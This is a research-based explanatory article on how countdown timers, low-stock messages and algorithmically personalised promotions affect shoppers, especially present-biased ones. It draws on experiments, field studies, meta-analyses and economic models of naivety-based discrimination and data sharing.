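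Earlier experiments had mixed results. According to Sugden and colleagues, Steffen Huck and Brian Wallace found that people searched too little when the first shop's offer was time-limited, but many participants seem not to have realised that the shop's price could be lower on a second visit. Brown, Viriyavipart and Wang instead found that buyers turned down time-limited offers more often than a computer program that searched optimally, and that buyers who did worse on a test of reflective thinking refused more of the good offers. In a third experiment, buyers could punish a seller after accepting its offer, and they tended to punish sellers who had set deadlines.

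Results on risk are also mixed. Some experiments reviewed by Sugden and colleagues found that people under time pressure avoid risk, which would favour the certain offer, and others found that they seek it. *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?*, the Journal of Consumer Research's summary of a meta-analysis, suggests that the effect depends on culture. Time pressure may increase risk-taking in societies where people are preoccupied with economic and physical security, and reduce it in societies where they have enough resources to cope with losses.

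### Loss, regret and urgency

Sellers often warn shoppers not to miss out, which appeals to a fear of loss. People tend to mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it. A shopper ordinarily would not buy a $50 lamp on sale for $40 if it is worth only $35 to her. But if she has come to think of the $10 discount as hers, and letting it expire feels like losing $6, she will buy the lamp to avoid that feeling. She would feel the same about a lamp that arrives next month, even though neither the pleasure nor most of the cost would be immediate, so this mechanism doesn't depend on present bias.

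Fear of regret could also make time-limited offers attractive. A shopper who refuses an offer may later find out that it was the best one, but if she accepts it and stops looking, she will never know whether she could have done better. Sugden and colleagues tested this by showing half the participants all the remaining prices after they accepted an offer. Accepting did not protect these participants from regret, so if fear of regret mattered, they should have accepted less often than the others. They accepted slightly more often in 2014 (65 percent against 59 percent) and slightly less often in 2018 (59 against 60 percent), but neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers note that the possible regrets were small, so regret could still matter for a flight or a house.

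People may also respond to urgency for its own sake. Zhu, Yang and Hsee (2018), in *The Mere Urgency Effect*, report five experiments in which people were more likely to choose a task with a lower payoff when it merely seemed about to expire. The researchers designed the experiments to rule out good reasons for choosing the urgent task, such as its being easier or paying off sooner and more reliably.

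In one experiment described by the Press Herald, 124 people could write one of two product reviews, one for three chocolates and the other for five. Almost everyone chose five. The researchers then gave another group 10 minutes to complete the three-chocolate review or 24 hours to complete the five-chocolate one. People could finish either review in the time allowed, but the short limit still made the smaller reward more popular.

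This differs from present bias because people were not choosing the smaller reward to get it sooner. The remedy also seems different. According to Government Executive (2018), Zhu found that a well-timed reminder of the larger payoff led people to choose the better task. A reminder should do less for a present-biased shopper, or for a gym member who keeps putting off cancelling.

The mere urgency effect appears to fit flash sales, since a shopper may deal with the expiring offer first and leave the comparison for later. But the experiments were about choosing tasks, and a purchase also costs money. Shorter deadlines do not always lead people to spend more, either. Medical Xpress (2018) describes other experiments in which people with a distant deadline for a task such as organising a party thought it was harder and committed more time and money to it.

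### Whether timers increase sales

Shops use countdown timers widely, but Hmurovic's doctoral thesis, *Temporally Designing the Consumer Experience* (2020), found surprisingly little evidence that they work. Most earlier research dealt with printed advertisements, coupons and supermarket flyers. Only half of the 34 studies she reviewed compared a time-limited offer with the same offer without a limit, and the results were inconsistent. In one set of experiments, a time limit made people more interested in buying when the discount was 20 or 50 percent, but made no difference or put them off when it was 5 percent.

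Hmurovic then ran 26 online studies with over 35,000 participants. The studies covered products worth about $5 to $3,500, and nearly all compared two versions of an offer that differed only in the time limit. This is the right comparison because a flash sale also includes a discount, which should raise sales on its own.

| Outcome | Number of tests | Average effect of the time limit | 95 percent interval |
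|---|---|---|---|
| Amount people would pay | 18 | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.03 |
| Intention to buy | 9 | 0.01 | −0.09 to 0.12 |
| Opinion of the website | 19 | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.01 |
| Share who bought with real money | 2 | −7 percentage points | −17 to 3 points |

(The first three rows are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. An effect of 0.2 is conventionally small.)

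Participants noticed the timers, thought they had much less time to buy, and considered the products slightly scarcer. But the timers did not make them value the products more, and the shortest timers slightly reduced what they would pay.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that a countdown makes a product more desirable, but they are less informative about search deterrence. A deadline can raise a shop's sales without changing what a coffee machine is worth to a shopper, by stopping her from looking elsewhere or by making her buy today instead of next week. A study that shows people one web page and asks what they would pay will miss both effects. The two tests with real money are more relevant, but they are too imprecise to rule out a rise in sales of up to 3 percentage points, which many retailers would consider worthwhile.

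Hmurovic, Lamberton and Goldsmith (2023) also conclude, in *Examining the Efficacy of Time Scarcity Marketing Promotions in Online Retail*, that time limits may not have the positive effects online that earlier researchers found in physical shops. They attribute this to persuasion knowledge, meaning that consumers recognise that a seller is trying to influence them and give the message less weight as a result. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Lamberton described an experiment that offered people 30 percent off pizza. When the discount was for one day only, people wondered whether the ingredients were about to go off or the restaurant had made too much dough.

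The time limit worked better when it had a reason outside the seller's control, such as the customer's birthday. Lamberton said that a Christmas sale also did slightly better than one with an arbitrary deadline, but only on the last day. The article does not say that time-limited offers reliably do better than the same offers without a limit, even when the limit has such a reason.

Suspicion is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is mixed. Hmurovic's thesis pooled four tests of whether time limits make people more suspicious and found no significant increase (0.06 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.19), but the later article did find an increase. Lamberton offers another explanation, which fits the search deterrence theory. Comparing shops online takes very little effort, whereas a shopper who dislikes a sale in a physical shop has to drive somewhere else.

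Retailers may keep using timers because they judge promotions by clicks. In an interview reported in Ubal and Canayaz's *The Decline of Limited-Time Offer Effectiveness* (2023), Hmurovic and her co-authors said the gains appeared mainly in steps that took almost no effort, such as opening an email or clicking on a Facebook ad. A marketing team that looks at clicks could therefore think a timer was working even if sales had not changed.

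Other researchers' findings are only partly consistent with this. Ladeira, Lim and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis on the Effects of Product Scarcity*, found that people were more likely to buy a product when it was scarce because of high demand, but not when the seller limited the time or quantity. *Scarcity tactics in marketing* (2022), a meta-analysis of 131 studies, found that time limits work best for products that people think hard about before buying. In an older study of furniture shoppers that Hmurovic reviews, however, time limits worked only on people who were not already looking for the product. Both results may be right, since one concerns types of product and the other types of shopper, but neither helps a seller or regulator much in predicting what a particular timer will do.

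### Timers that don't mean anything

Some offers stay open after their timers reach zero. If the shopper looking for a coffee machine believes a false timer, it harms her as much as a real one, because she buys without checking. Checking would have gained her $6 on average after subtracting the effort. The shop does better than with a real deadline because it can still sell to customers who come back late.

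It is less clear how shoppers react to false timers. *The Time is Ticking* (2023), an exploratory study of 245 people in a simulated online shop, compared a product with no offer, one with a discount, and one with the same kind of discount plus a false timer. People preferred the product when it was discounted, with or without the timer. But they called the timers manipulative and unethical, and the study concludes that such timers can put customers off both the offer and the website. This should matter more to a shop that relies on regular customers than to one that relies on new visitors.

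In a 2019 study, Arunesh Mathur and colleagues used software to visit about 11,000 shopping websites. Dickinson (2026) reports in *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers* that they found 140 sites, about 1.3 percent, where the advertised offer remained valid after the countdown timer had run out. They also found 22 companies that sold ready-made deceptive or manipulative designs, so a shop can add a false timer without any technical skill.

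Human inspectors found a higher share in a sweep published in January 2023, when the European Commission and national consumer authorities checked 399 online shops and found false countdown timers on 42 of them, or about 11 percent. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the authorities examined far fewer shops and chose them differently, and software probably misses some timers that a person would notice. Neither figure measures how many purchases false timers affect, since a single large retailer may have more customers than hundreds of small shops.

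## Low-stock and high-demand messages

Scarcity messages state that stock is low ("only 2 left") or that demand is high ("10 people are looking at this"). Unlike a countdown timer, they don't show how long a shopper has to buy, so she has to guess how soon the product will sell out and whether the seller is telling the truth. These messages are common. *Technology-mediated scarcity messages*, a review of 78 articles, cites research suggesting that more than a third of the products on Amazon can carry one at any given time.

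### How "only 2 left" can change a decision

A low-stock message can give a shopper true information that helps her plan, suggest that other people value the product, and make waiting feel risky. Present bias is relevant only to the last effect, and its role there is small.

In the coffee machine example, checking the rival shop's price takes $4 worth of effort. Checking saves the shopper $10 on average if the machine is still there when she comes back, and nothing if it has sold out. If p is the chance that it sells out in the meantime, checking is worth $10 × (1 − p), so she should buy immediately only if p is above 60 percent. With a β of 0.75, the future saving feels like $7.50 × (1 − p), and she buys immediately if p is above about 47 percent.

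Suppose she would put the risk at 10 percent without a message and at 70 percent with one. If the message is true and the real risk is 70 percent, it saves her $1 on average, because she would have checked without it. If the message is false and the real risk is 10 percent, she buys without checking and is $5 worse off on average.

Present bias complicates this only when the real risk is between 47 and 60 percent. At 50 percent, checking is worth $5 and takes $4 of effort, so a shopper with no present bias checks. A present-biased shopper values the $5 benefit at only $3.75, so she buys without checking. The honest message leaves her $1 worse off, because without it she would have thought the risk was low and checked.

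A well-informed buyer also considers how the shop uses its messages. If it shows them only on items that are nearly gone, she should believe them. If it also shows them on an equal number of well-stocked items, the risk for an item with a message is either 70 or 10 percent, or 40 percent on average, so she ignores the message and checks. She loses nothing on the well-stocked items, but the false messages still harm her because she can no longer tell which items are scarce and wastes her effort on those.

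Evidence that other people want a product is useful to a consumer if they know something about it that she doesn't. This is as true of a sofa that arrives in three months as of tonight's dinner, so it doesn't depend on present bias. Low stock can also suggest that a product is unpopular and the shop has stopped reordering it.

### What people say they would buy

Most research on scarcity asks people how likely they would be to buy a product in an imaginary shop or advertisement. Barton, Zlatevska and Oppewal, in *Scarcity tactics in marketing*, pooled 416 effects from 131 studies that compared scarce with non-scarce products. In the 193 effects on intention to buy, scarcity raised intention by 0.31 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.25 to 0.37). Limited editions and other restrictions by the seller raised it by 0.39, time limits by 0.34 and high demand by 0.28, but the differences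 between the three could easily be due to chance.

The effects varied more by type of product. Signs of high demand raised the intention to buy practical goods by 0.41 and goods bought for pleasure by only 0.17. If such signs worked by making an immediate treat harder to resist, the effect should be larger for goods bought for pleasure. Restrictions by the seller had no effect on practical goods and a large one (0.55) on goods bought for pleasure, probably because owning something rare is part of the pleasure.

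Only 15 of the 193 effects came from studies of actual rather than hypothetical scarcity, and 152 came from student samples. Neither the type of scarcity nor the type of sample made a statistically significant difference to the results, but all the studies measured what people said they would do.

The other large meta-analysis, by Ladeira and colleagues, pooled 335 effects from 37 articles and found almost the same average, 0.28. When Ladeira and colleagues report no effect for "urgency", they mean that limits on quantity (0.29) and time (0.40) did not differ significantly from each other. Both kinds of limit made people more inclined to buy.

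The two analyses reached different conclusions about which kind of scarcity works best. Ladeira and colleagues found a much larger effect for high demand (0.55) than for restricted supply (0.19), whereas Barton and colleagues found no reliable difference. One reason may be that Ladeira and colleagues combined intentions with opinions of a product's value and desirability, and included only articles from peer-reviewed journals. Studies of online messages also conflict. According to *Technology-mediated scarcity messages*, some found quantity limits more effective than time limits, some found the reverse, and some found no difference.

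Published average effects may also be too high. Hmurovic's large set of online studies found practically no effect of time limits on intentions, while both meta-analyses estimated the effect at more than a third of a standard deviation. Suspicion among online shoppers may explain part of the gap, but researchers may have been more likely to publish studies in which scarcity worked.

### What happens to sales

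In *Disclosing Product Availability in Online Retail*, Calvo, Cui and Wagner studied a flash-sale website that sold branded goods at an average discount of 57 percent and never restocked them during a sale. Once five units of a product remained, the page showed the true number left. The researchers had a year of data from 2014 on 190,696 products and 472,980 customers.

Products that sell down to five units are more popular than the rest, so simply comparing products with and without the message would exaggerate its effect. The researchers therefore formed 8,691 pairs of products from the same brand and category, with similar prices and similar sales up to that point. One product in each pair had started with less stock, so it reached five units and its page showed the message, while its partner's did not.

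After the message appeared, hourly sales were 13.6 percent higher than they would otherwise have been. The return rate rose by 17 percent, or about 0.6 percentage points, and sales minus returns rose by 12.5 percent. These figures imply about 14 more sales and one or two more returns for every 100 items the shop would otherwise have sold.

The message had its largest effect in the first hour, and it worked 2.4 times as well on deeply discounted products as on those with smaller discounts. Calvo and colleagues take this as evidence that customers were afraid of missing out rather than copying each other. If they were copying each other, a deep discount should weaken the effect, because someone who sees a product selling fast at 70 percent off can attribute its popularity to the price.

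The message might speed up sales without adding any, by leading people to buy today what they would have bought tomorrow. The researchers checked this with the pairs in which neither product sold out, and the effect was about the same. Among pairs in which both products sold out, the message did not significantly speed up sales, but returns rose and net sales fell. For popular products, the message seems only to have increased returns.

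Comparing pairs of products can't show how much the shop's total sales rose, because customers who bought a product with a message may have spent less on others. Results were similar when the researchers paired products from different categories, which makes such a shift in spending less likely but does not rule it out.

Messages about high demand had a smaller effect on Amazon, where some short-term deals show the percentage of stock already claimed. Calvo and colleagues cite a study by Ruomeng Cui and others, in which a 10 percent increase in past sales led 2.1 percent more customers to put the product in their basket in the next hour.

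Park, Rabinovich and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Disclosing Inventory-Scarcity Messages on Purchase Frequencies and Daily Sales*, studied the website of Bon-Ton, an ordinary American department store that restocked its goods and did not limit how long it sold them. Its pages showed "5 or less left in stock" when stock fell that low, but the source code contained the exact number, so the researchers could track it for 18 months.

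Customers bought slow-selling products sooner after the low-stock message appeared, with the average time between purchases falling from 4.85 to 4.13 days. But daily sales fell by 17.6 percent, from 0.77 to 0.63 units per product, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Inventory Scarcity Messages in Online Retailing Can Backfire*, which reports a sample of 199 products. These averages imply that customers went from buying nearly four units at a time to fewer than three. The drop was largest for products that people usually buy in quantity.

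Park and colleagues suggest that customers with no special discount available took low stock as a sign that a product was of poor quality or about to be discontinued. A simpler explanation is that a customer who wants eight towels cannot buy them when five are left. The researchers tried to remove this effect statistically, but the message always appeared when stock fell below six, so separating the effect of the message from that of low stock depends on their model. The study is good evidence that low stock and a message together reduce sales of such goods, and weaker evidence that the message does so by itself.

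A randomised experiment at Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, avoids this problem. In *Disclosing Low Product Availability*, Benjamin Knight and Dmitry Mitrofanov tested true warnings that items were running low, shown to a random sample of more than 840,000 customers. These customers became 25 percent less likely to buy those items and switched to well-stocked alternatives, as RetailWire's *Would online grocery benefit from low inventory alerts?* (2023) reports. Revenue per customer rose by 5.3 percent, and customers ordered 4.9 percent more often over time. Those who ordered a scarce item anyway and did not get it were also less annoyed.

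In a flash sale, waiting is the risky choice, because a customer who buys now secures the item. On Instacart, someone else collects the item from the shelf later, so a customer who orders something scarce may get nothing. Customers avoided that risk, and Boston College, where Mitrofanov teaches, reports that scarcity and copying others had little influence on them. In this case, buyers used the message as information, and the seller gained as a result.

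### A trial that counted returns

Sellers usually judge a message by sales, which don't show what customers think of the product once they have it. *The effects of pressure and self-assurance nudges on product purchases and returns* (Ghose, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial that tracked both sales and returns with one of the largest fashion retailers in Asia. Nearly 6,000 customers who opened a particular product page each saw one of several messages.

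Some of the messages pressured customers by saying that few items were left, that time was short or that other people were buying. Others reassured customers by helping them check that the style and size suited them or by giving them reasons to feel confident in their choice. NYU Stern's *Only One Left at this Price!* (2023) gives "Only x products left" as an example of pressure and "Check out the perfect size for you" as an example of reassurance.

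Ghose and colleagues found that pressure led to slightly more sales than reassurance but many more returns, so after subtracting returns the two did equally well. For example, a shop might sell 100 shirts with reassurance and get 25 back, or sell 110 with pressure and get 35 back. Customers keep 75 shirts either way, but with pressure the shop has to post, inspect and restock ten more.

The trial compared pressure with reassurance, so pressure may still have sold more than a page without any message would have. The main comparison also combines low-stock messages, time limits and social pressure, so it does not show which of them works best. The trial does show that a shop can get the same lasting sales without hurrying anyone. That is a stronger argument against pressure in fashion than on the flash-sale website, where customers returned only about 5 percent of what they bought. NYU Stern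 puts the return rate for online purchases in general at 30 percent.

### Why people send things back

Returns are evidence of regret because buyers make them after the sales pressure has gone. A customer who returns a shirt has tried it on and decided she would rather have the money, even though sending it back is a nuisance. This is better evidence than a survey, in which people may say they regret a purchase without minding enough to do anything about it.

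But hurried customers may also return more for reasons that have little to do with regret. Some may skip the size chart and then need the same shirt in a larger size. Others may be using the return policy sensibly. If only two shirts are left and returns are free, a careful shopper can order one to reserve it, keep looking elsewhere, and send it back if she finds something better. Her return looks the same in the data as an impulse buyer's. To separate these cases, researchers running a trial would have to ask customers why they returned things or vary the cost of returning them.

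Returns can also understate regret, particularly among present-biased customers. Suppose a dress turns out to be worth $30 to its buyer, the refund is $40 and returning it takes $8 worth of effort. Without present bias, she sends it back to gain $10 later for $8 of effort now. With a β of 0.75, the gain feels like $7.50, so she keeps it. Others mean to return things but put it off until it is too late. Lee (2022), in *Is returning a product worth my time?*, reports four studies in which people prompted to think about time were less willing to return a product. If a time-limited offer has the same effect, some of its buyers will keep things they don't want, and the seller will count them as satisfied.

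### Suspicious buyers and regretful ones

Scarcity messages can also drive customers away. In the four experiments and one field study in *When product scarcity backfires (or doesn’t)* (2025), people thought a retailer was less sincere if it offered a smaller quantity than they expected, and they were then less likely to buy. This effect was weaker when the retailer guaranteed that the product would be available in good time or blamed the limit on something outside its control. Time-limited offers also worked better when the limit had an outside reason, so shoppers may be suspicious of both kinds of limit in the same way.

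Some messages even encourage people to compare shops, the opposite of search deterrence. *Beyond the Shelf* describes four experiments on online scarcity. Messages about other shoppers and about time made people more inclined to look for the same product at another retailer, while messages about the product's stock did not. In the last experiment, a limit on how long the shop would hold an item in the basket led more people to choose a competitor offering the same product at the same price. People found the messages less credible, which made buying from that shop seem more inconvenient.

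These results suggest that a plain stock count irritates shoppers less than "10 people are looking at this", perhaps because they can use it and find it easier to believe. However, the results come mostly from people imagining a purchase, when going to another shop takes no effort.

People who do buy on impulse may be trying to avoid regret. *Will I regret not buying?* (He, Li and Liu, 2026) reports two laboratory experiments on how online reviews and scarcity messages affect the regret shoppers expect. Good reviews made people expect less regret if they bought a product and more if they didn't, and scarcity messages strengthened both effects. Fear of regretting a missed purchase drove impulse buying, while expected regret about having bought mattered much less.

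Anticipated regret is a different cause of impulse buying from present bias. The shopper is thinking about how she will feel later, and someone with a low β should, if anything, give that less weight. Sugden and colleagues found no sign of such regret in their price experiments, where little was at stake. *Will I regret not buying?* does not show whether people were right to buy, since a shopper who buys a coat on impulse to avoid regret may be happy with it.

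*Technology-mediated scarcity messages* notes that little is known about whether people undo purchases prompted by these messages or are satisfied with them, and it criticises the field for serving marketers. One study found that people who felt rejected were more susceptible to scarcity, and it recommended that marketers consider making customers feel excluded.

### How much people really buy

Purchase intentions are a poor guide to how much these messages increase sales. Suppose inclination to buy is normally distributed among a shop's visitors, and the most inclined 3 percent buy something. Shifting everyone by 0.31 standard deviations, the average in *Scarcity tactics in marketing*, would raise that share to 5.8 percent and nearly double sales. None of the studies that observed purchases found an increase close to this large.

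| | Message | Change in purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Calvo and colleagues | True count of the last five units in a flash sale | +13.6% hourly sales of the item, +12.5% after returns |
| Park and colleagues | "5 or less left in stock" on ordinary goods | −17.6% daily sales of the item |
| Knight and Mitrofanov | True warning that a grocery item is running low | Customers 25% less likely to buy the item |
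| Ghose and colleagues | Pressure instead of reassurance on a fashion page | Slightly more sales, no difference after returns |

The broadest figures come from Qubit, a company that sells website personalisation tools. It combined online experiments from many shops, mainly in retail and travel, using data from two billion customer visits and 120 million purchases, according to VentureBeat's *Analysis of 2 billion user stories explains how to compete with Amazon* (2017). MarketingCharts' *E-Commerce User Journey Analysis Reveals Highest Performing Personalization Techniques* reports that low-stock messages raised revenue per visitor by 2.9 percent, messages about what other customers were doing by 2.3 percent, and limited-time messages by 1.5 percent. Qubit had an interest in favourable results, although the accounting firm PwC reviewed its method. The figures do not seem to account for returns.

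A 2.9 percent increase across a whole shop is compatible with a 13.6 percent increase for single products. If products with a message make up a fifth of a shop's sales, and their extra sales don't replace sales of other products, a 13.6 percent increase on them raises total sales by 2.7 percent. True low-stock messages therefore probably add about an eighth to sales of heavily discounted products that the shop will not restock, and at most about 3 percent to a typical shop's revenue. For goods that customers can easily get later or elsewhere, the messages may add nothing or reduce sales. None of these studies measured customers' β, so the share of these gains that comes from present-biased buyers is unknown.

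## Personalised promotions and algorithmic targeting

A 3 percent rise in a shop's revenue may come from a small effect on every visitor or from a large effect on a few. If it comes from a few, the shop can earn more by finding those people and targeting only them. It can do this with personalised promotions, using data about each person to choose the content, size or timing of a discount, credit offer or message. Large sellers leave much of this work to software trained to raise sales. Such software can single out present-biased people even if nobody at the company knows about present bias.

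### How a system trained on sales can find present-biased shoppers

Suppose a shop charges $100 for an item that is worth $90 to each of two shoppers, who would both enjoy it immediately. Neither has savings, so paying today would mean going without something else today, and neither buys. The shop can offer to let them pay next month. The offer requires a $12 credit check, and each sale earns the shop $20 before that cost.

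One shopper has no present bias (β = 1), so she compares $90 now with $100 later and turns the offer down. The other has a β of 0.75, so she compares $90 with $75 and accepts. If the shop makes the offer to both, it spends $24 to earn $20 and loses $4. If it makes the offer only to the present-biased shopper, it makes a profit of $8 and she loses $10.

The shop can target its offers without knowing any customer's β. It only needs to know how likely each customer is to buy because of the offer. If an offer costs $12 and a sale is worth $20, the offer is profitable when that chance is above 60 percent.

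To estimate the chance, the shop makes the offer to a random sample of customers and compares their purchases with those of customers who did not get it. The software then searches the customers' records for patterns in what they buy, when they shop or how they pay that go with a larger gap between the two groups. It uses these patterns to predict how other customers would respond, and the shop makes the offer to those whose predicted chance is above 60 percent. If the shop keeps making random offers to a small group, the software can keep its predictions up to date.

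Suppose half the shop's customers are like the steady shopper and half like the present-biased one. An offer to a random customer succeeds half the time and loses the shop $2 on average, so a shop without data would drop it. Suppose also that 80 percent of the present-biased customers, but only 30 percent of the steady ones, order a lot of takeaways just after payday. About 73 percent of customers with this habit would accept the offer. For every 100 offers to them, the shop earns about $255 and the buyers lose about $727. Better prediction has made a harmful offer profitable, although the software has found only that people who order takeaways after payday tend to accept credit.

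The same sales figures could come from an offer that helps people. Suppose a third shopper has no present bias but is short of cash, and the item is worth $120 to her. She buys only if she can pay next month, and is then $20 better off. Software that counts only sales treats her the same as the present-biased shopper who lost $10. If fewer than two thirds of the people who accept are present-biased, buyers as a group gain. Counting returns would not help much, because a dinner can't be returned.

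### Choosing the moment and the terms

The shopper who gave in to the $40 dinner would have declined to order it a week ahead. Someone who values the dinner at $45 would accept at either time. Software that tries both times will learn to contact the first shopper only in the evening.

The company has unintentionally made the same comparison that researchers use to estimate β. Its result is no more reliable than theirs, because she may order that evening only because she is more tired than she expected.

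Software can also test how much of the price to postpone. Suppose the shop asks the present-biased shopper for part of the $100 today and the rest next month. She gives today's part full weight and the rest three-quarters weight, so a $60 deposit makes the price feel like 60 + 0.75 × 40 = $90, the most she will accept. By trying different deposits, a shop can find the largest one she will accept and so reduce its loss if she never pays the rest.

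The shop cannot tell from this limit how biased she is. Another shopper, with a β of 0.5 and a value of $80 for the item, would also accept a deposit of up to $60, since 60 + 0.5 × 40 = 80. She would lose $20 by buying, compared with $10 for the first shopper. The shop's records and its most profitable terms would be the same for both.

### A retailer's daily coupons

Some large companies take similar steps. Baek, Ma and Mitrofanov (2025), in *Personalized Promotions in Practice*, describe a system they built for an American home decor retailer with annual revenue in the billions. The retailer emails its customers a coupon every day for 10, 12, 15, 17 or 20 percent off an entire order. The software predicts how likely each customer is to buy at each discount, using data such as when she joined, what she has looked at, how often she opens the emails and which coupons she has received.

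The software then picks the coupon with the highest expected revenue. If a customer has a 2 percent chance of buying at 10 percent off and a 2.1 percent chance at 20 percent off, the smaller discount brings in more (0.9 × 2 = 1.8 against 0.8 × 2.1 = 1.68). If another customer's chances are 1 percent and 1.3 percent, the larger discount brings in more (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 against 0.9 × 1 = 0.9). An employee adjusts one number each day to make the discounts more or less generous overall. A small group of customers gets random coupons, which gives the researchers data unaffected by the software's choices.

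Baek and colleagues tested the system on more than 20 million customers in May and June 2024. Half got coupons from the new software, and half from the retailer's previous method, which sorted customers into rough groups. The new software raised revenue per customer by 4.5 percent. The previous method also gave different customers different coupons, so this gain comes from finer targeting. The retailer adopted the system for all customers that August and September.

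The software sent big discounts to customers who needed a reason to buy and small ones to those who were going to buy anyway. Customers who opened the most emails tended to get the best coupons. This looks like a shop finding out who cares about price. Present bias should also have little effect on purchases of cushions and lamps that arrive days later, at least in the beta-delta model. The researchers did not measure anyone's β, so they cannot rule out that present-biased people responded more strongly than others.

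They did find a different influence, which economists call a reference effect. People who had recently seen a good coupon were less likely to buy with the next one. Baek and colleagues worked out in theory how a seller should respond if customers remember only the best coupon of the past few days. The seller should repeat poor offers until people forget the good one, then make a single generous offer. With a memory of three days, the sequence might be 15 percent off for three days, 12 percent for three days and then 20 percent once. A customer may buy on the seventh day because 20 percent looks good beside 12, and the sequence would work equally well on someone with a β of 1.

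The retailer's managers wanted to see why a customer got a good coupon, and the software's structure allowed this. Baek and colleagues contrast this software with a system for Alibaba's livestream shopping, where people watch influencers present products. That system works in real time and uses deep reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions produce the best results over time. If such a system came to rely on a customer's weakness, its operators would find it harder to notice.

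### Informed and biased buyers

A seller who sets a price for each person wants to know the most that person would pay. Bar-Gill, in *Algorithmic Price Discrimination*, points out that this amount depends on people's misperceptions as well as their preferences. In the shop example, the present-biased shopper would agree to pay up to $120 next month for an item worth $90 to her, because that payment feels like 0.75 × $120 = $90 today. A steady shopper who values the item at $120 would also agree to pay $120. If the shop charges both of them $120, the steady shopper breaks even and the present-biased one loses $30.

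In *Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets*, Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen (2023) compare a market where everyone sees the same product at the same price with one where algorithms vary both. They conclude that this variation generally helps well-informed, rational buyers, who get products that suit them, but often harms buyers who lack information or reason badly. Examples of the harm include useless baldness cures, pointless insurance and good products sold at inflated prices. The danger predates algorithms, but they argue that algorithms increase it by identifying which mistake each person tends to make.

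Bar-Gill and Sunstein's book *Algorithmic Harm* (2025) lists a focus on the short term among the biases that algorithms can exploit. In a reply to critics published in June under the same main title, Bar-Gill and Sunstein (2026) discuss some benefits of personalisation, some costs of forbidding it, and doubts about whether their preferred remedies are feasible. They maintain that unsophisticated consumers are especially vulnerable, but accept that a ban would take something valuable from other people.

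The argument shows where to expect harm, but not how much. Bar-Gill and colleagues note that real markets contain both better and worse informed buyers, and that the effect on buyers as a group depends on the mix. Informed buyers don't always gain. A shop that knows exactly what an item is worth to a rational customer can charge her that amount, leaving her no benefit from the purchase, unless a competitor offers a lower price.

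### When a seller knows who is naive

The present-biased shopper in the first example loses $10 whether or not she knows about her bias. But a seller who wants to profit from a contract has to find people who do not foresee their own behaviour. Making them different offers because of this is called naivety-based discrimination. In *Naïveté-Based Discrimination*, Heidhues and Kőszegi (2017) ask how it affects welfare, the combined benefit to buyers and sellers.

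The model starts with a bank that has no competitors and whose accounts cost it nothing to run. Every customer benefits from having an account and from an occasional overdraft. Naive customers overdraw more than they expect to, for example because they mistime a bill, and get nothing out of the extra overdrafts. A higher overdraft fee earns the bank more from these mistakes, but it also deters useful overdrafts. This makes the account less attractive, so the bank has to charge less for the account itself.

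The table shows their example for a bank with equal numbers of naive and sophisticated customers. The overdraft fee is per unit of overdraft, and the dollar figures are averages per customer.

| | Overdraft fee | Sophisticated customer gets | Naive customer gets | Bank gets | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bank, same fee for all | $1 | $0 | −$2 | $5.50 | $4.50 |
| One bank, tailored fees | $0 or $2 | $0 | −$4 | $6.00 | $4.00 |
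| Competing banks, same fee for all | $1 | $5.50 | $3.50 | $0 | $4.50 |
| Competing banks, tailored fees | $0 or $2 | $5.00 | $3.00 | $0 | $4.00 |

When the bank can recognise naive customers, it doubles their overdraft fee and drops the fee for everyone else. Fees reduce welfare by deterring useful overdrafts, and this loss grows faster than the fee. A $1 fee causes a loss of $0.50 per customer, and a $2 fee causes a loss of $2. Because half the customers are naive, the average loss rises from $0.50 to $1 per customer.

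Competition doesn't prevent this. Naive customers don't expect to pay the extra fees, so a bank can't attract them by cutting those fees. Banks instead compete by making the account itself cheaper, and under a single fee this subsidy also benefits sophisticated customers. Once banks can tell the two groups apart, sophisticated customers lose the subsidy and naive customers pay higher fees, so both are worse off.

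The result is the opposite if some people overdraw more because they find it more convenient. A bank that can recognise them will charge them more for the account and drop the overdraft fee, which raises welfare. If such people are the majority, a bank that cannot tell customers apart may set a price that shuts out everyone else, while a bank that can tell them apart can serve both groups. The same data and software could therefore raise or lower welfare, depending on why some customers overdraw more.

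Heidhues and Kőszegi show that the effect of targeting also depends on whose purchases the seller distorts in order to exploit naive people. In their model of the credit market, which develops the 2010 model of overconfident borrowers, lenders distort everyone's borrowing. They offer oversized loans so that naive borrowers will pay more unexpected interest, and sophisticated borrowers take the same loans. Lenders who can identify naive borrowers lend them even more and lend the others less. The extra harm to naive borrowers outweighs the benefit to the others as long as borrowers are prudent, which in economics means roughly that uncertainty about their income makes them save more.

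On mobile phone plans with expensive extra minutes, naive customers go over their limit, while sophisticated ones give up useful calls to avoid the charge. If the phone company could tell exactly which customers were naive, it would stop charging sophisticated customers for extra minutes, and this waste would disappear. If it can tell only imperfectly, welfare often falls. In car showrooms, sellers persuade naive buyers to pay for useless extras such as rust-proofing, while sophisticated buyers refuse. Knowing who is naive changes nothing here because sellers already offer the extras to everyone.

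Welfare in this sense doesn't fall when a dollar moves from a customer to a company, so a naive phone customer could pay much more in fees while welfare rises. According to Heidhues and Kőszegi, naivety-based discrimination never makes some people better off without making others worse off, and naive customers usually lose out. They acknowledge that direct evidence of the practice is limited but think companies probably engage in it, since companies have the incentive and the data.

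### Sharing data with sellers

Some people might protect themselves from targeting by withholding the data that sellers need for it. *Data Privacy and Algorithmic Inequality* (Liu, Sockin and Xiong, 2023) models a platform that shares customers' data with two kinds of firm. Some sell ordinary goods, such as music and clothes, and use the data to find people who want their products. Others sell temptation goods, which benefit nobody and attract only weak-willed people.

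Strong-willed people gain from sharing their data, because they see more of what they want and ignore the rest. Weak-willed people gain in the same way but also see more temptations, because they cannot share data with ordinary firms without also sharing it with firms that sell temptations. When they can choose, the most easily tempted opt out. This protects them only partly, because firms can infer things about them from the data other people share. If almost everyone shares, opting out may achieve so little that even the most easily tempted share too.

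Liu and colleagues find that sharing everybody's data gives the highest welfare when self-control problems are mild, sharing nobody's is best when they are severe, and letting people choose is best in between. In all three cases, full sharing produces the widest gap between strong-willed and weak-willed people.

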